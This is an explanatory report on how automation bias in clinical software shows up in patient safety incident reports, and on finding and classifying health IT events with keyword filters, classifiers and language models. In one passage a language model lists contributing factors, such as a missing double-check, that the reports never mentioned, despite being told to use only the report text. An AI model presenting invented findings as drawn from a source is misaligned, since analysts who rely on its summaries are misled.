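# Automation Bias in Patient Safety Incident Reports on Health Information Technology

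## What incident reports record and what automation bias means

Clinicians use software to prescribe drugs, read test results and check doses, and the software is sometimes wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. For example, a physician may accept a dose shown on a screen even though the patient's chart contradicts it. If the patient is harmed, or nearly harmed, someone may write an incident report describing the event, usually in a short free-text account with some coded fields. Hospitals, state agencies and regulators hold millions of these reports.

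Analysts cannot calculate from incident reports how often software misled clinicians. They would need a count of every time clinicians encountered wrong output, including the times they noticed the error and carried on safely, and no reporting system collects that count. A single report can still show how a clinician came to act on wrong information on a screen, if the person who wrote it knew and included this.

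### Incidents, near misses and hazards

Health information technology (health IT) means the software and hardware that people use to record, move, display or interpret clinical information, such as electronic records, order entry and decision support. *Health Information Technology Adverse Event Reporting* (Mardon, Olinger and colleagues, 2014) gives the definition used in US federal reporting forms, which excludes any integral part of an implant or an item of medical equipment. Under that definition, a ward's prescribing program is health IT, but the dose limiter inside an infusion pump is not.

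Reporting systems and safety organizations define "incident" differently. In its Common Formats, a set of standard definitions and forms, the US federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) uses the word only for events that reached the patient, whether or not they caused harm. In Pennsylvania's state system, an incident is an event that caused no unanticipated injury needing more than first aid, and anything worse is a "serious event", as the system's head of data science explains in Patient Safety Beat's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*. A wrong dose that puts a patient in intensive care is therefore an incident under AHRQ's definition but a serious event in Pennsylvania. *Patient Safety Definitions*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), defines an incident more broadly as any event or circumstance that caused unnecessary harm or could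 have. This report uses the broad sense because anyone who pools reports from several systems needs it.

A near miss is an event that would have reached or harmed the patient if someone had not intercepted it. A hazard, which AHRQ calls an "unsafe condition", is a circumstance that could cause harm but has not yet done so. For example, a dosing program with no upper limit for one drug is a hazard from the day it is installed. A near miss occurs when the program lets an overdose through and a pharmacist stops it.

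Harm can be physical, emotional or psychological, according to the National Quality Forum's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), which accompany a US list of serious reportable events. The Joint Commission, which accredits US health care organizations, calls the most serious cases sentinel events. Its *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) applies the term to patient safety events that reach a patient and result in death, permanent harm or severe harm. The policy also lists specific events, including radiotherapy at more than 25% above the planned dose. That entry applies whether a person or a program caused the excess. An analyst therefore cannot find automation bias by severity and has to start from some other feature of the report.

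### Commission and omission errors

Experimenters define automation bias by how the user thinks. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, describe people who use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This heuristic, or mental shortcut, can lead users to act on wrong automated output (a commission error) or to fail to notice or act on a problem because the automation did not signal it (an omission error).

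In a hypothetical hospital, order software checks every dose against the patient's weight. A child weighs 20 kilograms and needs a drug at 10 milligrams per kilogram, so the correct dose is 200 milligrams. The program has the weight recorded as 20 pounds, warns that 200 milligrams is too much and proposes 90. The physician makes a commission error by accepting 90 despite having weighed the child that morning, and the child gets less than half the proper dose. On another day, the physician types 2,000 milligrams for the same child. The program has no upper limit for this drug, so no warning appears. The physician takes the lack of a warning as approval and signs the order, which is an omission error.

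### Slips, alert fatigue and reasonable reliance

The extra zero in the second case is a typing slip rather than automation bias, because the physician had no automated output to trust when typing it. Automation bias could only have come in afterwards, if the physician relied on the absence of a warning instead of rereading the order. Lyell and colleagues could distinguish the two because they built opportunities for omission and commission errors into a simulated prescribing system. In their study, 120 medical students each prescribed for nine scenarios and made 1,049 errors in total. Of these, 735 arose where the researchers had planted an opportunity, and the other 314 were mostly transcription mistakes. Reviewers of incident reports don't know in advance where such opportunities were, so they must infer where an error began.

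Alert fatigue is the opposite of automation bias in that it leads clinicians to give automated output too little weight. A clinician who has dismissed dozens of pointless warnings dismisses the correct one too. The patient can receive the same overdose either way, so a report that says only "overdose given" does not distinguish alert fatigue from an omission error. The reviewer has to know whether an alert appeared. *How to Identify Unsafe Conditions with Health IT*, a guide from ONC, the federal office that coordinates health IT, lists a system's failure to alert separately from a user's ignoring or overriding an alert.

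Reasonable reliance on a usually correct tool is much harder to distinguish from bias. *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a systematic review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), included only studies whose participants could verify the automation and do the task by hand. Forty of 890 papers qualified, six of them in health care. The same condition makes sense for incident reports, because a nurse with no second source to consult had little choice but to follow the screen.

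Deferring to the tool can be right even when a second source is available. Suppose a dosing program makes an error in one of every 1,000 orders, and a physician's mental arithmetic is wrong, independently, in one of every 100. When the two disagree, the program is right about ten times in eleven. A physician who defers to it is following the evidence but will still occasionally give a wrong dose. Only those wrong doses are likely to produce an incident report, and in hindsight each one looks like automation bias.

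People also check a technology less when it has been reliable. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* uses a related term, automation complacency, for monitoring a technology less often or less vigilantly because one expects no error. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a mistake when the system is generally reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and at the end of a shift. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, although both groups could have checked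 the suggestions against the images. The researchers simulated the tool, so the size of the fall may differ in a working clinic.

A missed problem is limited evidence of automation bias, because people also miss problems without decision support. In the prescribing experiment, students missed the planted error in 159 of 324 scenarios (49%) with no decision support and in 277 of 356 (78%) with support that failed to warn them. If the first figure is a fair guide to what the students would have done unaided, more than 60% of the misses under the faulty system would have happened anyway. The difference was much larger for commission errors. Students left out a safe drug in 64% of scenarios after a false alert, against 7% with no support. An incident report is like a single scenario from the faulty-support group with no comparison group, so a reviewer has better grounds for suspecting automation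 bias when someone followed a wrong alert than when someone missed a problem the system didn't flag. The participants were students using a simulated system, and the proportions on a ward may well differ.

### Who writes the reports, and what prompts them

The rate of automation bias would be the number of times clinicians followed wrong output divided by the number of times wrong output reached them. Lyell and colleagues knew the second number because they had set it themselves. Hospitals do not know it, and none of the main kinds of reporting system provides it.

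Most reports begin when a member of staff notices something wrong and thinks it worth writing up. AHRQ's *Reporting Patient Safety Events* (2019) describes voluntary systems in which the nurse, pharmacist or physician close to an event writes the first account, although physicians generally do not use them. Relying on staff to notice problems is a particular difficulty for studying automation bias, because a clinician who still trusts what the screen shows sees nothing to report. In AHRQ's terms, the reports supply part of a numerator (some fraction of the events) and no denominator (the patients who were vulnerable to such an event). Institutions therefore differ on whether to celebrate a rise in reports as a sign of a healthy reporting culture or a fall as a sign of safer care, and the counts alone cannot show which interpretation is right.

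Some reporting is required by state rules. More than 30 states and the District of Columbia have statutes, regulations or policies on reporting serious events, according to the National Quality Forum. Under these rules, a health care facility submits a report when an event meets the state's definition. Pennsylvania, unusually, also requires reports of harmless events. Its facilities sent more than 300,000 reports in 2024, and about 96% were incidents as the state defines them. Requirements to report events do not oblige facilities to count the orders that went through without trouble, or the wrong alerts that clinicians rightly dismissed. Jones, the state's head of data science, told Patient Safety Beat that a rise in reports more often reflects better recognition and reporting than more events. She also wondered whether a clinician's refusal of an unsuitable recommendation from an AI tool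 counts as an event. If facilities decide that it does not, their reports will omit the cases in which clinicians resisted wrong output.

Sentinel events differ from events under the state schemes because accredited organizations must analyze them but need not report them to the Joint Commission. Becker's Hospital Review's *11 most common sentinel events in 2024* gives a figure of 1,575 voluntary reports for that year. The Joint Commission considers these reports a small portion of the true number of events and warns against using them to draw conclusions about frequency or trends.

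According to the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, manufacturers, importers and the facilities that use medical devices must report adverse events involving them to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while clinicians, patients and consumers may do so voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. A manufacturer reports after learning of a death, a serious injury or a malfunction, so the person who writes the report often was not with the patient. The FDA receives over two million reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. It does not know how often each device is used, and in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* it rules out using the reports to evaluate event rates, follow them over time or compare them between devices.

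The number of records in MAUDE is also an unreliable count of events. If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a voluntary reporter all describe one malfunction, the database gains four event records, while a single summary report can cover many events. In March 2026 the FDA announced that a new system, AEMS, would replace MAUDE that May, so the same kind of data may now appear under either name.

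Patient safety organizations (PSOs) are US bodies that collect and analyze safety reports from care providers under legal confidentiality. Congress provided for them in 2005 so that hospitals could share their failures without giving evidence to people suing them. Hospital staff still write the original reports, but the hospital decides whether to work with a PSO and how much to share. One summary of these data by the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) draws on 2,558,126 reports. Percentages calculated from these data describe only what hospitals chose to share, and the data don't include counts of the patients or orders from which the reports arose.

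### From the bedside to a database row

PSQH, a patient safety magazine, recounts a case that shows how much a report can leave out. A prescriber ordered 300 milligrams of Dilantin, a seizure drug. A staff member accepted diltiazem, a heart drug with a similar name, in the pharmacy's order entry software. The ward's automated dispensing cabinet then displayed diltiazem, but a handwritten entry in the administration record showed the correct drug. The nurse noticed the discrepancy and followed the cabinet's display. By the next morning, the patient had significantly low blood pressure and a slow heart rate.

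PSQH attributes both the pharmacy error and the nurse's error to automation bias. The evidence for this is good in the nurse's case, but only because the nurse saw the conflict and preferred the display. The pharmacy error could as easily have been a slip between two similar names, depending on what the staff member saw and thought.

Suppose that the hospital files this event in the ordinary way. The person who discovers the slow heart rate may write the first account, knowing which drug the patient swallowed but not that a colleague had compared two sources before giving it. Nor is the software's part obvious. In ONC's *How to Identify and Address Unsafe Conditions Associated with Health IT*, a federal webinar, the speaker called it a basic problem to help frontline clinicians and risk managers see the role of health IT in an event at all. "Wrong drug given, physician informed" would be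 a natural thing to write. Someone then fills in the coded fields, and on a form that follows the Common Formats the result might look like this:

| Field | Plausible entry |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Medication |
| Kind of report | Incident (reached the patient) |
| Level of harm | Some harm |
| Health IT implicated | Yes, no, unknown or blank |
| Contributing factor | Staff inattention, or accuracy of data |

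The fourth row could realistically be blank. Mardon and colleagues studied the databases of two large PSOs and found that only 4% of events in one, and about half in the other, had any answer to the questions on health IT. Where staff did mark health IT as involved, the most common contributing factors were communication among staff (40–42%), staff inattention (33–34%) and the accuracy of data (21–23%). None of these is a good description of a nurse who compared two drug names and believed the screen. The same row would also describe a nurse who never looked at the handwritten record, one who looked and misread it, and one who took the wrong package from the right drawer.

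Hospitals often customize their forms, then lose more detail when they convert the answers to the Common Formats. Mardon and colleagues call this conversion costly and inherently limited. The free text can restore some of the lost detail. When Mardon and colleagues used it to recode events with the classification of health IT problems that Magrabi and colleagues published in 2012, they found that the narratives often added useful detail but still left out relevant facts.

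If the hospital blamed the dispensing cabinet and told its manufacturer, the event could also reach MAUDE in a report written by the manufacturer. The FDA's list of fields includes the device problem, the operator of the device, the reporter's occupation and the location of the event. It has no field for what the operator saw, checked or believed. That information can appear only in the narrative, which the FDA redacts for confidential material and stores in a separate text file. An analyst who downloads only the coded files would learn that a nurse operated the device in a hospital and see a code for the device problem.

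An interview is most likely to reveal the nurse's reasons. The Joint Commission expects a systematic analysis of the causes of a sentinel event within 45 business days, and an investigator could use it to ask why the nurse followed the screen instead of the handwriting. The hospital does not have to send the analysis to anyone unless it reports the event, and the requirement would apply to the Dilantin patient only if the harm was severe enough to count as a sentinel event.

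## Finding health IT events among free-text reports

An analyst has to find the report of the Dilantin case before anyone can study why the nurse believed the screen. It may be one of several hundred thousand reports, most of them about falls, infections and other events that didn't involve software. Its codes may show only that a patient got the wrong drug. To find reports like this one, the analyst can filter on coded fields, search for keywords, train a program to sort the reports or use a large language model.

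Recall and precision measure how well each of these searches works. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of relevant reports that the search finds. Precision is the share of returned reports that are relevant. A search that returns the whole database has perfect recall but very low precision.

### Coded fields and keywords

Filtering on a coded field takes seconds, and two analysts who run the same filter get the same reports. But it finds a report only if someone filled in the field, and Mardon and colleagues found that staff often leave the health IT questions blank.

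Staff may also reasonably code a health IT event under another category. Jabin (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems*, gives the example of duplicate drug orders in computerized order entry, which people have reported both as medication incidents and as health IT incidents. An analyst who retrieves only the reports coded as health IT will miss the others. Adding more options to the form may not help much. MedStar, a US hospital group, lets staff flag a possible AI problem in its reporting system, but MedStar's Ratwani calls this "a weak solution" in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, because staff may blame the problem on something else.

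Keyword searches can find relevant reports whatever code the reporter chose, and anyone can see why a search returned a particular report. However, they miss reports that do not contain the keywords. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), which runs Pennsylvania's reporting system, asks staff to write "AI" in the narrative because its analysts may not otherwise recognize that AI was involved.

Device reports are easier to search in one respect, because they usually name a product. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying and Synchronizing Health Information Technology (HIT) Events*, examined the 45 structured device fields in MAUDE and found most of them blank or of little use, except for the device's generic name and the manufacturer's name. They built a filter from 58 keywords for the generic name, such as "order entry" and "picture archiving", and 16 for the manufacturer. The filter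 cut the 860,915 reports from 2015 to 4,871. Two experts read a random 490 of these and judged that 312 (63.7%) concerned health IT, compared with an estimated 0.1% of MAUDE as a whole.

If that sample was representative, the filter caught about 3,100 health IT reports, or 0.36% of the year's total. The estimate of 0.1% was therefore too low for 2015, at least under the experts' definition, which left out implants, defibrillators and glucose monitors. Nobody read the 856,000 reports that the filter rejected, so its recall is unknown. Keyword lists also go out of date. MAUDE gained about 1,000 generic names a year from 2010, and the researchers kept their keywords short to try to catch new variants.

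### Why most flagged reports are false alarms

A text classifier is a program that uses reports people have already sorted to identify which words tend to appear in the relevant ones. It can use combinations of words that no analyst would think to search for. It works less well for health IT events because they are rare.

Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports and 0.2% of them, or 200, concern health IT, about the share that researchers found in one Australian collection. A classifier with 90% sensitivity finds 180 of the 200. Its specificity, the share of irrelevant reports that it correctly rejects, is 95%, so it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,800 reports, or 4,990. The analyst receives 5,170 reports, and only 3.5% of them concern health IT.

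The classifier still saves a great deal of work, since it reduces the reports to read from 100,000 to 5,170. But counting the flagged reports without reading them would overstate the number of health IT events by a factor of about 26. Even perfect sensitivity, which would find all 200 events, would raise precision only to 3.9%. For half of the flagged reports to be relevant, specificity would have to be about 99.8%.

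The same classifier performs very differently when the share of relevant reports changes:

| Relevant share of 100,000 reports | Relevant reports flagged | Irrelevant reports flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 4 or 5 | 5,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.2% | 180 | 4,990 | 3.5% |
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% |
| 63.7% | 57,330 | 1,815 | 96.9% |

Researchers often test classifiers on a balanced set, in which half of the reports are relevant. The third row shows that precision on such a set is almost useless for predicting precision in a real database. The last row uses the share of relevant reports that Kang and colleagues obtained after filtering, and it shows why an analyst might filter on device names before classifying the text. However, any events that the filter removes never reach the classifier.

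Chai, Anthony and colleagues (2013) encountered the base-rate problem with real data in *Using statistical text classification to identify health information technology incidents*. They took 570,272 MAUDE reports from January 2008 to July 2010, of which 1,534 concerned health IT, and used logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each word a weight. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.995 on balanced data and 0.954 on data with a realistic share of health IT reports, about 0.3%.

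The second score shows that a classifier can work even when events are rare. However, training on balanced data raised recall to 0.989 and cut precision to 0.165, or about five false alarms for each true event. If the researchers measured this on the realistic mix, as seems likely, the classifier rejected more than 98% of the irrelevant reports, but most of the reports it returned were still irrelevant.

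The right balance between false alarms and missed events depends on what the analyst wants. Kang and colleagues wanted a clean collection of examples. After filtering, they trained classifiers on the narratives, and the best reached 88.6% accuracy. By accepting only reports that another of their classifiers scored above 0.7, they could remove more than 90% of the false alarms while losing nearly half of the true events. That loss is acceptable to someone who wants cases to learn from, but it would make a count of events unreliable.

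### Classifiers for machine learning events

Reports on devices that use machine learning are rarer still. Wang, Lyell and colleagues (2023), in *Automating the Identification of Safety Events Involving Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, started with 275 such reports that researchers had found in MAUDE by hand. They added 5,393,062 general reports, so about one in 20,000 was relevant. They trained four classifiers on three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest, which contained 68 relevant reports. One classifier used the report's text, one the generic device type, one the brand name, and one all three.

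The combined classifier did best on the test set, with an F1 score of 97%, but it failed on 895,627 newer reports, flagging 7,707 of them. The researchers suspect overfitting, meaning that the classifier had learned peculiarities of its few training examples. The other three classifiers together flagged only 52 of the newer reports, of which 40 were relevant.

The device type and brand classifiers flagged only true health IT events. By subtraction, the text classifier produced all 12 false alarms and found just one true event that the others missed. It is still worth keeping because the other two recognize products like those in their training data, and only the text classifier found new devices.

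The paper gives these three classifiers a recall of 72% to 76% on the test set, but it also states that they missed 22 to 27 of the 68 relevant reports, which would make their recall 60% to 68%. Recall on the newer reports is unknown because the researchers checked only the flagged ones. Wang and Magrabi (2025), in *Applying large language models to AI safety*, have since described a platform that does the same task with a language model.

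An event that involves machine learning also does not necessarily involve automation bias. All three classifiers agreed on 29 of the newer events, and 26 of those involved problems acquiring data from imaging systems. Two involved an ECG device that misread the user's heart rhythm. Those two are the most relevant to automation bias, but they would be examples of it only if someone relied on the device's reading.

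Some researchers search clinical data instead of incident reports. *Using automated methods to detect safety problems with health information technology* (2023), a scoping review, covers 45 studies published between 2010 and mid-2021. Twenty-seven looked for errors in how people used electronic records and order entry systems, sometimes by searching for unusual prescriptions or laboratory results. The review argues for this approach because clinicians' reports often arrive well after the event. Searching the data could also catch a wrong dose that nobody reported because everyone trusted the screen. However, a prescription doesn't record why the physician signed it, and the review found that much remains to be learned about how such methods perform in real settings.

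### Language models as search tools

Language models have already been trained on a large amount of other text, so they need fewer examples than an ordinary classifier. *Assessing the transferability of BERT to patient safety* (2025) tested BERT, an early and fairly small language model, on Australian incident reports after further training on 2,860 reports of ten incident types. BERT's F-scores were above 89% on every test set, including 6,000 reports from a separate hospital-level system, while smaller neural networks reached 81%.

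Testing a classifier on a separate system is important because hospitals have their own forms and abbreviations, and the classifier can come to depend on them. *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports* (2025) used a similar check in radiation oncology, training models on one institution's reports and testing them on a held-out part of an outside collection of 571 reports.

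Larger models need no labeled reports. An analyst can describe the event in ordinary language and ask for details that no field records. *Leveraging LLMs to Understand Narratives in MAUDE Reports* (Shi and Gong, 2025) used GPT-4-turbo to identify surgical procedures that the codes had left out. In AI Sweden's *Large language models to analyze healthcare incidents* (2026), Magnus Kjellberg of the Västra Götaland region argues for collecting free text and letting AI classify it later, because fields chosen early may prove wrong. Another Swedish region, Västmanland, had trained about 400 people to code medication incidents, but their coding was uneven and up to 30% of the incidents were missing. According to the region's chief medical officer, a language model now classifies these incidents as well as expert pharmacists do.

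Results are worse for why an event happened than for what happened. Denecke and Paula (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Analysing Safety Risks in Healthcare Incident Reports*, ran Gemma-2, a model small enough for a laptop, on 10,063 Swiss reports and checked 100 of the results by hand. The model identified the event correctly in 90% of them, the cause in 84% and the contributing factors in 72%. In nine cases it listed contributing factors although the report described none, despite an instruction to use only information from the text. One report recorded little more than that a patient had received the wrong oxycodone product, and the model added the lack of a double-check system as a contributing factor. It could just as easily add automation bias, such as a nurse's misplaced trust in a screen, to a report that doesn't mention it.

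Zhang and Gu (2025), in *Is LLM a Reliable Risk Detector?*, asked five models to find human and technical risk factors in Japanese reports on electronic records. They compared the models' answers for 115 reports with those of human experts, using 21 possible factors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best recall, 0.75, but about half of the factors it listed were not on the experts' list. GPT-4o had the best precision, 0.51. Its accuracy was 81%, but that measure gives credit for every factor correctly left out, which again inflates the score when categories are rare.

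All five of those models date from 2024, and newer ones read reports much better. In *PSEBench*, Han, Young and colleagues (2026) tested how well 15 models could judge whether an event must be reported under Minnesota's rules, using 5,074 artificial reports generated from real Japanese incidents. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 95.3% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 94.6%.

The models did less well when a definite answer was not justified. Some reports lacked a deciding fact, which the models could ask for. The best F1 scores were 88% for recognizing these reports and just under 78% for asking about the right facts. Other reports gave all the facts, but the rules did not cover the case, so the correct answer was "uncertain". GPT-5.5 scored 80% on recognizing these and GPT-5 only 13%, although GPT-5's overall accuracy was 90%. This weakness is serious for finding automation bias, because real reports so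 often leave out what the clinician saw and checked.

Repeatability is another concern. IT Brew's *For healthcare LLMs, unhelmeted does not compute* (2024) describes a Columbia University study of 54,000 hospital reports in which a language model did no better than a simple text-string search. Kathryn Burford, the lead researcher, was more troubled that repeating the experiment might not give the same results. The model's accuracy is no longer a good guide to that of current models, but an analyst comparing this year's count with last year's still has to check that the same search returns the same reports.

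### Searching for automation bias

Automation bias is harder to find in reports than a printer fault, because reporters write "printer" but seldom write "automation bias", and many would not think of the event in those terms. For the hypothetical physician who accepted 90 milligrams instead of 200 because the program had the child's 20 kilograms recorded as 20 pounds, the report might read "underdose given, weight entered incorrectly". A search for "weight" would return it along with many reports that have nothing to do with software. Omission errors are even harder to find. If a program fails to warn about a tenfold overdose, the reporter may not mention the program at all, because it did nothing that the reporter could see.

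Searching for phrases such as "no alert" or "as per system" would catch some cases and is worth trying first, but it is hard to predict every way someone might describe an event. Rebecca Jones, Pennsylvania's data director, gave Patient Safety Beat the example of workarounds, the unofficial methods staff use to get past an obstacle. She thinks large language models could find such reports by their meaning and return fewer irrelevant ones, with people still overseeing the work. This was an expectation, as her team was still looking into secure ways to use the models.

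Models will probably find cases that keywords miss. Before relying on them to identify automation bias, an analyst would have to turn the definition into questions that a reader can answer from the report. Does the report show that the software's output was wrong or missing? Did the clinician have other evidence but follow the software anyway? The model should be able to answer that the report doesn't contain the information, and it should quote the passage behind each positive answer so that a reviewer can catch motives that aren't in the report.

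Two people would then need to code a sample of reports independently, without seeing the model's answers. Kang's two experts agreed closely on whether a report concerned health IT, with a kappa of 0.9 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement on automation bias would probably be lower, because identifying it depends on what the clinician was thinking. If the experts can't agree, a high score for the model against one expert's labels means little. The analyst should also repeat the search with the same version of the model and try it on another hospital's reports.

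Recall is the hardest thing to establish. Suppose that a model flags 500 of 100,000 reports and reviewers confirm automation bias in 50. They then read a random sample of 1,000 unflagged reports and find no more cases. At the 95% confidence level, this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or nearly 300 missed cases among the 99,500 unflagged reports. The model's recall could therefore be anywhere from 14% to 100%. Reviewers can narrow the range by reading more of the unflagged reports where missed cases are likely, such as reports of wrong doses in wards that use order entry, and weighting the results for the uneven sampling.

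## Classifying what went wrong

A search may return several hundred reports about health IT. To learn from them as a group, an analyst usually sorts them with a published classification, a list of categories with definitions and examples. Two reports of similar overdoses can then go under one heading, even if one nurse wrote "computer glitch" and the other "wrong dose on screen". But anyone who later works only from the codes cannot recover a detail that had no code. For a study of automation bias, the most important detail is whether the clinician relied on the software.

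### The classification by Magrabi and colleagues

Farah Magrabi of Macquarie University in Sydney and colleagues developed the best-known classification for health IT incidents. A 2017 literature review found that 10 of 18 incident investigations had used it, according to *A health IT-related classification system* by the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, a government agency. The current version, which the Commission published in 2019, has 24 categories in four dimensions.

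Nine categories, grouped under availability and infrastructure, cover failures such as a broken printer, a network outage or a login that doesn't work. Five cover how people use the system, and six cover problems with the system itself. The last four, under "Transitions and need for vigilance", cover situations such as software updates or periods when a hospital keeps some records on paper. None of these four concerns how closely clinicians check the software.

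Four categories matter most for automation bias:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 2.3 Use error | Any error in using the system that leads to wrong entry or retrieval of information, such as missing the last page of a discharge summary |
| 2.4 Cognitive load | Interruptions or multitasking while someone uses the system |
| 3.1 Wrong output or display error | Errors in what the system shows or prints, such as a label with no dose on it |
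| 3.4 Local configuration | Decision support that the hospital has not set up, or has set up wrongly, so that the system allows a duplicate drug order, for example |

Multitasking makes people less likely to catch a system's mistake, but the code for cognitive load describes only the clinician's working conditions. A clinician may check the screen against the chart, or fail to, under any workload.

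Magrabi and colleagues built the classification from reports rather than from a theory of error. They looked for "natural categories", which *Towards safer, better healthcare* describes as groups of problems that can share a solution. For *An analysis of computer-related patient safety incidents* (2010), Magrabi, Ong and colleagues searched 42,616 incidents from one Australian state and found 99 that involved computers. They used a quarter of these to identify categories, and two coders then independently classified the rest. This produced 32 types of problem, grouped mainly by whether they occurred as information entered a computer, moved between computers or came out again, with a further group for general technical faults.

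This first version had gaps in its coverage of software. Magrabi, Ong and colleagues (2012), in *Using FDA reports to inform a classification for health information technology*, found 436 relevant events in MAUDE, which led them to add categories for software functionality, system configuration, interfaces with devices and network configuration. Category 3.4, which an analyst would use for many missing alerts, probably comes from the system configuration category.

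The researchers later tested the classification on 850 incidents from the English National Health Service and 90 from Australian general practice. Macquarie University's *Classifying patient safety incidents involving digital health* reports that a 2017 systematic review of 34 studies needed no new categories. These results are good evidence that the classification covers the problems people report, but much weaker evidence about problems they leave out. If reporters seldom write that they trusted a screen, researchers will not derive a category for trust from the reports, and testing the categories on more reports of the same kind will not reveal the omission.

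In May 2018, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 20405, a technical specification on recording and reporting safety events that involve health software. Macquarie University and the Australian Commission both state that ISO based the specification on the classification, although the Commission gives the year as 2019. However, the introduction to ISO's *Health informatics* (2018) mentions the classification only as an example of academic research that helped in preparing the document, along with reporting systems in the United States, England and Japan. ISO confirmed the specification in November 2025, and it remains in force.

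Anyone comparing studies has to check which version of the list the coders used. It had 36 types in 2012 and now has 24 categories, and some researchers have added their own. For example, Cheung, van der Veen and colleagues added terms when they applied it to Dutch medication incidents in *Classification of medication incidents associated with information technology* (2013).

### Other schemes for the same reports

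Dean Sittig and Hardeep Singh's sociotechnical model, published in 2010, divides the setting in which people use health IT into eight dimensions:

- hardware and software
- clinical content
- the interface between user and computer
- people
- how staff divide up their work and keep each other informed
- the organization's own policies
- outside pressures, including regulation
- how the organization checks that the system is working

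An event can involve several of these at once. *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* (Jabin, 2026) applied the model to a monitoring system failure in a Swedish heart intensive care unit and made an entry under all eight. This is useful for understanding one case in depth but less useful for counting, since a code that applies to nearly every event does not help to distinguish them.

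In *Development of a Taxonomy for Medication-Related Patient Safety Events*, Wyatt, Benning and colleagues (2020) compared several classification schemes on the same 80 incident reports about children's medication at the Mayo Clinic. A single reviewer could confidently classify 69 reports (86%) with the sociotechnical model but only 49 (61%) with an extended version of Magrabi's classification. This is partly because the sociotechnical model's categories are broad. "People", for instance, includes developers, support staff, clinicians and patients.

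The reviewer also tried both schemes on 140 help desk tickets and could classify nearly all of them with either one. IT staff had added notes to the tickets about the cause of the problem and how they fixed it, whereas the incident reports often had only the reporter's account. The incident reports were therefore hard to classify mainly because they lacked information, not because the schemes lacked categories. The hospital's safety committee eventually chose a scheme whose categories covered why an event happened as well as what happened, even though it fitted only 36% of the incident reports.

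The AHRQ Common Formats differ because the hospital's own staff fill them in, so the first person to classify an event may have little time and no training in coding. Becker's Hospital Review's *AHRQ publishes Common Formats for adverse event reporting on health information technology* describes how AHRQ revised its form for devices and medical supplies to include health IT events.

The World Health Organization's International Classification for Patient Safety covers incidents of all kinds in health care and sorts them into thirteen types. *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* gives "computer malfunction" as an example of the type for medical devices and equipment, alongside broken or unsterile surgical tools. In *The need for a refined classification system and national incident reporting system*, Jabin (2024) recalls having to file health IT incidents under medical devices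 because the classification has no separate type for them. It does have places to record how someone detected an incident and what limited the harm, which Jabin found most health IT schemes lack.

Finland has a newer scheme for hospitals with advanced electronic records. *Classification of Electronic Health Record–Related Patient Safety Incidents* (Palojoki, Saranto and colleagues, 2021) revises eight categories from an existing Finnish risk assessment tool, using reports from a university hospital that was installing a new system. The final version has 13 main classes, and the largest include interface problems, usability problems and problems with the record's medication section. The researchers created the medication class as a compromise because they could see that this section had caused the incidents but could not determine how.

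The schemes also differ in what they count:

| Scheme | What the coder classifies | Codes for one report |
|---|---|---|
| Magrabi and colleagues | Each problem in the report | One or more |
| Sittig and Singh | The parts of the setting that played a role | Often several |
| AHRQ Common Formats | The event | A type of event, plus contributing factors |
| WHO classification | The incident | A main type, sometimes a second, plus outcome, detection and contributing factors |
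| Palojoki and colleagues | The incident | One main class, often with a subclass |

These differences can distort comparisons. The 436 events that Magrabi and colleagues took from MAUDE contained 712 problems, so a category with 10% of the problems could appear in as many as 16% of the events. In the Finnish study, the counts in the main classes add up to 427, the number of reports classified. A report that described both a wrong dose on the screen and a missing alert would count twice in the American data and once in the Finnish data.

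### How well coders agree

Two people who classify the same report may choose different codes. If p is the share of reports on which they agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, then:

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

When Wyatt's two reviewers applied their hospital's new scheme to fresh incident reports, they agreed on 87.8% of them, with a kappa of 0.69. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 61% by chance, so the raw percentage overstates the coding's reliability.

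Palojoki and colleagues reported only raw agreement, which was 97.7% on the main class. Correcting for chance would make little difference. If both coders used the classes in the published proportions, they would agree by chance on only about 16% of reports, and kappa would be above 0.95. However, the team had already been through seven rounds of coding and discussion, and it set aside 74 of the 501 reports because they contained too little information. Counting all 74 as disagreements would lower agreement to 83%. That is the worst case, but an analyst who has to classify all of an ordinary hospital's reports could not leave out the vague ones.

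An earlier Finnish study, *An analysis of electronic health record–related patient safety incidents* (Palojoki, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2016), reports a kappa of 0.97. Two researchers matched the categories of Finland's national reporting system to Magrabi's, and the kappa measures their agreement on those matches, not on how to code individual reports. One Finnish category, for insufficient or unclear patient information, fitted both input problems and output problems. The researchers counted it mainly as input, and that decision determined how 731 of the 2,379 reports were classified.

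The 2012 study calculated kappa for the major categories of Magrabi's own classification and for the consequences of events. Good agreement on major categories would not show that coders can reliably distinguish narrower ones, such as display errors and configuration errors.

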